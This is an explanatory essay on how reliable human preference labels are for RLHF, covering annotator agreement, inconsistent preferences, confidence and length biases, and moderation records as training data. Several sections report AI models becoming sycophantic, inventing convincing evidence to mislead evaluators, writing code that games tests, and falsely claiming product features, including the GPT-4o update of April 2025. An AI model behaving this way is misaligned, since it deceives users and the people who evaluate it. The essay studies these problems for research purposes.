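Agreement between students was not clearly higher for comparisons than for ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons when strength of preference was included. Two students chose the same answer 59% of the time when they compared answers directly, and their ratings implied the same choice 54% of the time.

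A student's ratings and direct choices also often didn't match. The two formats gave the same result for 60% of the judgments. In 28%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 12% the student's preference reversed. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. The students had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", so all these figures are probably worse than they would be in a commercial project.

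*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%. Comparisons remove that source of disagreement, so they probably help most when annotators haven't been trained in what each score means.

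### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two annotators err independently and equally often. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose annotators choose between two options, make errors independently and are equally accurate, at better than chance. If two of them agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. This gain in accuracy is the argument for buying several cheap labels per item.

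OpenAI's summarisation data allows a rough test of the assumption that people make labelling mistakes independently. Under that assumption, annotators who agree with each other 72% of the time should be right 83% of the time, and researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time should be right 84% of the time. The annotators should then agree with the researchers on about 72% of comparisons, and the majority vote of three annotators should agree with the researchers on about 79%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 72% and 77%. The assumption therefore held up fairly well, and mistakes common to several annotators might explain the small shortfall.

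But this test can't detect a mistake that annotators and researchers both make. Suppose that everybody chooses the same wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs, and that errors on the rest are independent. Agreement of 73% would mean that each annotator is right only 63% of the time, and a majority of three only about 70%. Adding annotators can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. The next section covers how common such shared errors are.

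The calculation also works only if there is a right answer. When tastes differ, as in the earlier example of a three-to-one split, two careful annotators will often disagree without either making a mistake.

### Asking the same person again

Having the same person judge an item twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. If annotators have firm but different tastes, each should repeat their own choices. Such tests are rare.

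One of the few recent results comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they repeated the choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

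With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Still, the participants were no more consistent with themselves than OpenAI's annotators were with each other, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and should have had clearer views than a hired annotator.

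Liu and colleagues' proposal to catch careless annotators by showing them some pairs twice would be weaker if careful annotators repeat only 68% of their choices, rather than the 95% assumed earlier. An annotator who chose at random on a fifth of the pairs would then repeat 64% of their choices, and the difference would be hard to notice.

Evidence is mixed on whether annotators' judgments drift gradually. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites earlier work in which annotators' agreement with themselves fell over time. OpenAI tracked how often its annotators preferred human-written reference summaries to those of a fixed model, and saw little change during the project. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift over 20 judgments, although their participants worked faster towards the end.

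To test memory for choices, Wu asked 50 participants to choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice on a new page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the rejected answer, labelled as the one the participant had selected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen the answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

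The experiment is weaker evidence that the choices were unreliable than it first appears. Participants chose before the swap, and the new page didn't show the two answers together, so someone could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which text they had picked. The result is stronger evidence against using written explanations to check quality, because explanations of choices people had never made were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

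### Does the annotator have a preference?

Survey researchers have two explanations for why people change their answers. The first is a non-attitude, a reply from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random replies when asked the same political question months apart. The second is a constructed preference, an opinion formed while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. It may be sincere, but a different wording can bring other considerations to mind and change the answer.

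Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that RLHF wrongly treats both kinds of reply as settled preferences. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had given different scores to similar material. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Two scores by the same person counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the changes in each dataset. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

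Both rates should be interpreted with caution. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same reply, so in more than half the person was scoring something different the second time. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on almost 44,000 pairs. That larger pool presumably includes many different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

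The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of a child whom the user wanted to befriend online. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better test. On those, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

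The two questions in that pair may be less equivalent than they look. On average, annotators scored the first version 15 points higher, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. For two questions about the college degrees of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

The rate also depends on the 15-point threshold. Requiring a change of two standard deviations for the individual annotator instead lowered the rate in the wider PRISM pool from 54% to 21%. A 15-point shift often wouldn't change which reply an annotator prefers. In the speech study, half of the people who read two replies and picked a winner had scored them at least 34 points apart.

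### Sorting 44 repeats into four kinds

The strictest test in the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues uses 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four kinds:

| Kind | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
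| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers included only repeat ratings that differed by at least 15 points. A person who scored "Hi there!" at 80 every time would not appear in the table.

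The division into four kinds is even less well supported. To assign the categories, the researchers considered what each exchange was about, how good the reply was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to care about them. They then cite the close link between content and category as support for the scheme, although they had assigned the categories partly by content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

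Other explanations fit several of the cases. PRISM participants scored each reply beside other models' replies to the same message, so a plain "Hi there!" might score high next to a bad greeting and low next to a charming one. By the paper's definition, that would be a constructed preference, not a non-attitude. A second set of coders could at least show whether other people would sort the cases the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran such a check on their own list of reasons for disagreement and got kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

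### The 18.6% of verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall result. For each annotator, they measured how much harm scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. They treated a high ratio as a sign of weak preferences. On average the ratios were below 1, so most annotators' scores varied less within a theme than would be expected by chance.

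The half of the annotators with lower ratios scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five, which decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the verdicts.

The 18.6% figure is probably too high, because it appears to add two separate counts together. According to the appendix, removing the less consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Removing the more consistent half flipped 11 prompts, or about 7%, so part of the effect may come from changing who votes on borderline prompts.

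The ratio may not measure inconsistency either, because prompts within one theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to both, but may be the more careful judge. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The result shows that a safety label can depend on which annotators a project keeps, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better.

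### Objections and cheaper tests

One objection is that some annotators weren't paying attention, in which case better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with content and wording. But people can pass an occasional check and still be bored, and boredom seems most likely when the item is a greeting. Their finding that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency is more helpful, since it suggests that a project can't screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

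The researchers also argue that averaging over many labels won't remove a bias that pushes most people the same way. They answer the suggestion that a better statistical model could absorb the errors by arguing that a reply with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. Treating the two differently is sound in principle, but it requires a reliable way to tell them apart, which the 44 cases don't provide. The researchers concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in commercial data, or whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that it would, since leaving out annotators who agreed less with others did not help its summarisation reward models.

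They also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to checkable rewards, but point out that people still decide what counts as safe or acceptable.

They propose repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone answering at random but not to distinguish fairly careful people from very careful ones. Reaching that number also requires each person to label many items. Going by the released data, each of HelpSteer3's annotators would have seen only one or two repeats.

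Having annotators label the same item twice can't show that they have misread a word such as "helpful" in the guidelines, because they can make the same mistake both times. Finding that out requires asking them how they read the instructions.

### Rater state shift, an untested hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that a person's choices might also change because of "rater state shift", a sustained change in an annotator's mood, attention or self-control that working conditions help to cause. For example, people who have spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical advice.

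Their arithmetic shows why more labels wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from annotators under such strain, and that it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, however many people vote. Agreement statistics wouldn't reveal the problem, because annotators under the same strain would tend to shift in the same direction.

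Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that this happens. The research they cite on psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they assumed the size of the shift in their example. The stable ratings in the speech study are not evidence against the idea, because Broukhim and colleagues had removed distressing material.

Only one of their five predictions is directly about annotators: their preference for comforting answers should grow with exposure to disturbing content. Testing it requires work histories that vendors and developers hold. The other four are about finished models, for example that they offer more comfort on prompts about loneliness than on neutral ones. A company may have trained its model to do that on purpose, so the pattern would be weak evidence about the annotators. A vendor could test the idea more directly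 by randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral work and then giving both groups the same comparisons.

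## Do annotators choose the better answer?

Annotators can agree with one another, and with their own earlier choices, and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks whether people use only a tenth of their brains. One answer says yes and mentions an unnamed study, and the other says no. If the annotators believe the myth, they will consistently pick the first answer, and majority votes, kappa and repeated items will all show high agreement. To catch the mistake, someone has to check the labels against something other than the annotators' opinions, such as a reference work, a careful expert or, for code, the result of running it.

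Shared mistakes are especially damaging in training, because training pushes the model towards whatever annotators approve of. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this worry in 2021. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Annotators sometimes choose an answer because it looks right, when another answer is more accurate.
2. A reward model trained on their choices gives higher scores to the features that made the answer look right, such as confidence or agreement with the user.
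3. Training against those scores makes these features more common.
4. People with the same blind spots then test the new model, approve of its answers more often, and conclude that it has improved.

The evidence that annotators make such choices is good. It gets patchier further down the list.

### Confidence hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a separate group to mark specific faults in the same texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

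The researchers then had models write 1,500 more answers, using hidden instructions to sound authoritative, cautious, simple or technical. They also checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the real error rates. Crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

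Checking whether annotators agreed would probably not have revealed the problem. In the first experiment, crowd workers agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance.

The main weakness is that the researchers supplied the "expert" labels themselves. They had a hypothesis to test and concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score, but this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

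Asking annotators about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. When the researchers showed crowd workers an answer written for a different prompt, the workers marked it as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their bad first impression of the answer apparently affected the rest of their ratings.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human feedback encourages it, using 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the annotator's choice from those features. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of new pairs,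 about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of an answer being preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, and annotators favored truthful answers too. GPT-4 also judged which answers were truthful, so the analysis can't account for errors that GPT-4 missed.

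In a separate test, crowd workers chose between two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other persuasively agreed. Across 266 misconceptions, workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time on the misconceptions that were hardest to spot. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time across all 266.

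These rates are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary data would show. The researchers used a reward model to pick each persuasive reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowd workers couldn't look anything up.

Agreement is also often the right response, so simple counts of agreeable answers are misleading. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, used a model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

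| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic comparisons, 2022 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena votes | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate. That describes Community Alignment fairly well but fits Arena poorly, because Arena's gap was largest when the user was in the wrong. Such a user might insist, for example, that it was fair to read a partner's private messages. Arena's visitors vote on replies to their own messages, so they may be judging whether they behaved badly. Hired annotators have less at stake, which could explain part of the difference, although the three collections also used different prompts and models. The result has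 some practical importance because Nvidia trains reward models partly on Arena votes.

### Length and formatting

Annotators also tend to favour longer answers. This isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may be more helpful, but a model trained on their choices can learn to pad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange began writing longer answers of lower quality. Since 2024, Arena has offered rankings that adjust for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. This makes the rankings fairer, but developers who train on the raw votes are still using biased data.

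### How a slight preference can grow

A preference of six percentage points sounds harmless, but training can enlarge it. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, the RLHF objective described earlier reaches its maximum when

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(gap / β)

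With β at 0.1, the odds that the model agrees with users rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

Training amplifies good preferences by the same arithmetic. Suppose annotators also choose the correct answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, which gives it an advantage of 0.4. When the user is mistaken, the correct answer now leads by 0.2 overall, and training would raise its share from 50% to 89%. The danger is greatest on questions where annotators can't tell which answer is correct, because that advantage disappears and training favors the answer that agrees with the user.

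*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism formally and shows that, to a first approximation, sycophancy rises when answers endorsing the user's belief score higher on average than the alternatives. It also derives a reward penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

Experiments on real models give mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, the model being trained repeated them more often. That model was already sycophantic before this stage began.

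Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up that last point by testing three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy tests after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates demonstrations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

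This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence about human annotators. The three models learned through direct preference optimisation or a related method, not from a reward model. Their published recipes also relied mainly on preferences produced by other models. Demonstrations often come from existing chatbots, which may themselves have become sycophantic through human feedback.

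OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% between the end of preference training and the final model, after a stage with checkable rewards. This was one of the largest increases late in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

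### Does training raise approval without raising accuracy?

Wen and colleagues tested the argument's conclusion on people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning were correct. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten.

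| Task | Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

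Accuracy barely changed. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people ran but failed the full set.

Researchers have often cited this as a natural example of RLHF teaching a model to mislead. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story at all. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn which answer was correct and could only learn to argue well.

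They repeated the story experiment that used Arena votes, this time with a newer model, the full stories and other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't rerun the part with people. A smaller fault affected the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

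*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the setup as realistic. They argue that training software often cuts off long inputs, and that annotators in a hurry don't read long documents either. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because the readers in their study had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read.

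The critique substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result. But the measurements of people are still valid, and they show that experienced readers accept many more false answers from a model trained only to persuade. The critics also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger effect in a simulated shop. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, a model claimed that a product had the requested feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information, up from 20.9% before training. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still claimed the product had it 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. The model's estimated beliefs about the products changed much less than its claims. The reward was based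 on customer satisfaction before the product arrived, so the result shows the effect of asking for feedback too early more than the effect of careless annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert quotes a reply that treated a user's claim to be God as a momentous step.

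In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes probably increased sycophancy by favouring agreeable answers.

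OpenAI's automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response had been positive.

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it measured user approval again, through thumbs-up votes, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good.

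OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Release tests now include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
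- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Announcements cover even subtle updates and list known limitations.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no results that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. The case is also stronger evidence about users than about paid annotators, who follow guidelines and usually have no personal stake in the conversation. Still, the case includes every stage of the argument, including testers who mistook approval for improvement.

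### Do experts choose better?

Expertise helps most when the expert knows the relevant facts and has time to check them. Wen and colleagues hired people with suitable experience and paid them more for correct judgments, but these evaluators still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about stories.

Some judgments are hard even for specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by a model. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so there was no answer key. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

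Before discussion, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted. Across all judgments, agreement after discussion was 49%. It rose only among judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on 65 comparisons.

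One test for AI models includes only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would favor the same proposal in an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs, and the best model tested did so in 60%. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, which allowed a more direct comparison, and agreement was 83%.

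The 77% measures agreement on pairs selected for being clear-cut. It doesn't show how often the preferred proposal would have led to better research. All ten researchers came from two organisations and might share fashionable opinions.

Recordings of the discussions showed that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time would probably help with both. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Repeating the study with more time per proposal could test whether the 53% reflects haste or the difficulty of the question.

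### Help from another model

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing annotators critiques written by a model to help them catch errors they might miss, but warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. If they did, their labels would only repeat the model's opinion.

The form of the help seems to make a large difference. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI-written answers with an AI assistant. People became more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging how far to trust it. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

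*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system that they knew was usually but not always right. The simple forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage. Arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong, but people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was false, perhaps because they looked for support for what they had just read.

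Paying for accuracy may not overcome this deference. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that a model had filled in for tables of emissions data. A bonus for the top performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer of the model's mistakes through. However, more than half of the annotators hadn't answered the questions about their attitudes to AI.

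Earlier experiments had found larger benefits from simple assistance. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed data from that work and found that the human judges had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. Annotators will have that advantage less often as models improve.

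## Moderation rules, personal opinions and the meaning of disagreement

Annotators can use an encyclopedia to check whether people use only a tenth of their brains, but not to determine whether a joke is hateful. When two annotators disagree about the joke, the meaning of their disagreement depends on their instructions.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking annotators for labels. In rule-based ("prescriptive") annotation, annotators apply a single standard set by the guidelines, whether or not they like it. In opinion-based ("descriptive") annotation, they say what they personally think, as in a survey. Disagreement about a rule means that somebody made a mistake or that the rule is unclear, while disagreement between opinions may be what the project wanted to measure.

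### One post, judged both ways

In an invented example, someone posts about a rival club on a football forum: "Their fans are vermin. Keep them out of our city." Many of the rival club's supporters belong to a religious minority. The forum bans posts that dehumanise people because of their religion, race, nationality, sex or disability.

Suppose 20 moderators apply the rule. If 19 allow the post and one removes it, that moderator has probably misapplied the rule, perhaps by treating football fans as a protected group. If they split 11 to 9, the problem is more likely the rule, because it doesn't cover attacks on a club that people associate with a religion. The forum can add a sentence about such cases, which should remove most of the disagreement.

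Suppose the forum asks 200 members whether they personally find the post hateful, and 92 say yes. No amount of training should remove that split. If the forum stores only the majority's answer, "not hateful", it discards most of what it learned.

Some of the 92 may have misread the post or clicked carelessly. Such errors are harder to detect in an opinion survey because there is no correct answer to compare with. A low kappa on opinions shows that the posts are divisive, but it is a poor measure of the annotators' quality.

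Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

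The third group was asked about criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people giving opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Without detailed guidelines, they apparently fell back on their own views. A project that tells annotators to "label hate speech according to our definition" but defines it in one sentence will therefore collect opinions and probably mistake them for rulings.

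### From a moderator's decision to a training label

Websites already hold millions of rule-based judgments in their moderation records, which makes those records tempting as training data. A typical decision passes through five stages:

1. Policy: the platform turns its public rules into internal instructions. A whistleblower shared a 300-page set used by Facebook's moderators in 2021.
2. Queue: user reports, automatic classifiers and sometimes random samples determine which posts a moderator sees.
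3. Decision: the moderator records which rule the post broke, if any, and what to do about it.
4. Appeal: the person who wrote the post may object, and a second moderator may reverse the decision.
5. Export: a program copies the post and some of these fields into a training file.

Exporting moderation decisions as training data can introduce errors even if every moderator did a good job. If the export includes the first decision but not the result of the appeal, a post that the platform restored will stay in the training file as a violation. Including appeals fixes only part of this, because many people never appeal, and a second moderator might have overturned some of the decisions that nobody challenged.

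Platforms also take enforcement action for reasons other than harm. A platform may remove a harmless post because of a copyright complaint or a court order. Closing a spammer's account may remove hundreds of ordinary posts. A platform may leave up a post that breaks a rule because the post is newsworthy. An export that treats "removed" as "harmful" will mislabel all of these posts, so it should include both the action taken and the rule the moderator found broken.

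### Only flagged posts get reviewed

Suppose a site has a million posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. Users report 5,000 posts, including 400 of the violations, and moderators review only the reported posts. Violations make up 8% of the reviewed posts but 0.1% of all posts on the site. A classifier trained only on reviewed posts has no examples of the ordinary, unreported posts it will mostly be used on. Adding the unreported posts to the training data as harmless examples would mislabel 600 of the 1,000 violations.

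Violations that users don't report also differ from those they do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that people don't report prohibited content they went looking for, and that rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to track. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, therefore also draws a daily random sample from everything users viewed. Posts that are widely seen or look risky are more likely to be selected, and each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The resulting prevalence estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

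When violations are rare, random sampling can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a site has a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and a labeller, human or machine, finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts. That gives 900 correct flags and 999 false ones. Dobi and colleagues report that experts who check such mistakes at Pinterest usually find borderline material, which makes the mistakes less embarrassing but still wrong under the written policy.

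### Old labels under new rules

If the football forum extends its rule to cover sports fans in June, a moderator who allowed the "vermin" post in May and one who removes an identical post in July are both right. As with the changed guidelines for InstructGPT, a training file that doesn't record policy versions will contain contradictory labels for the same words. A classifier trained on that file can at best predict a score between the two labels.

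*Case as Judge* (2026) identifies three ways a new policy can make old labels obsolete: it may add a label, move the boundary of an existing one, or change the outcome for a kind of content. A moved boundary is the hardest to notice because the label's name stays the same.

Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026). This lets a developer find the labels that a policy change affects and have people judge those posts again.

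### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI built a moderation classifier. The researchers started with written categories for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories had levels of severity, so a derogatory stereotype and a call to kill a group received different labels. The researchers found that these subdivisions reduced disagreement. They also met regularly with annotators to discuss difficult cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

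To find enough examples, they combined posts chosen at random, posts that the current model scored as probably harmful, and posts it was unsure about. In an experiment, about 40% of posts chosen this way received at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of posts chosen purely at random. The random portion kept some of the data representative of ordinary use.

Raw agreement between annotators and an auditor is misleadingly high when harmful posts are rare. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten posts that annotators had marked as harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the model rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, to find violations the annotators had missed.

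OpenAI also split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the other half's labels. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of disputed labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. This method finds isolated mistakes with little effort, but if annotators make the same mistake throughout the data, both models will probably learn it and fail to flag it.

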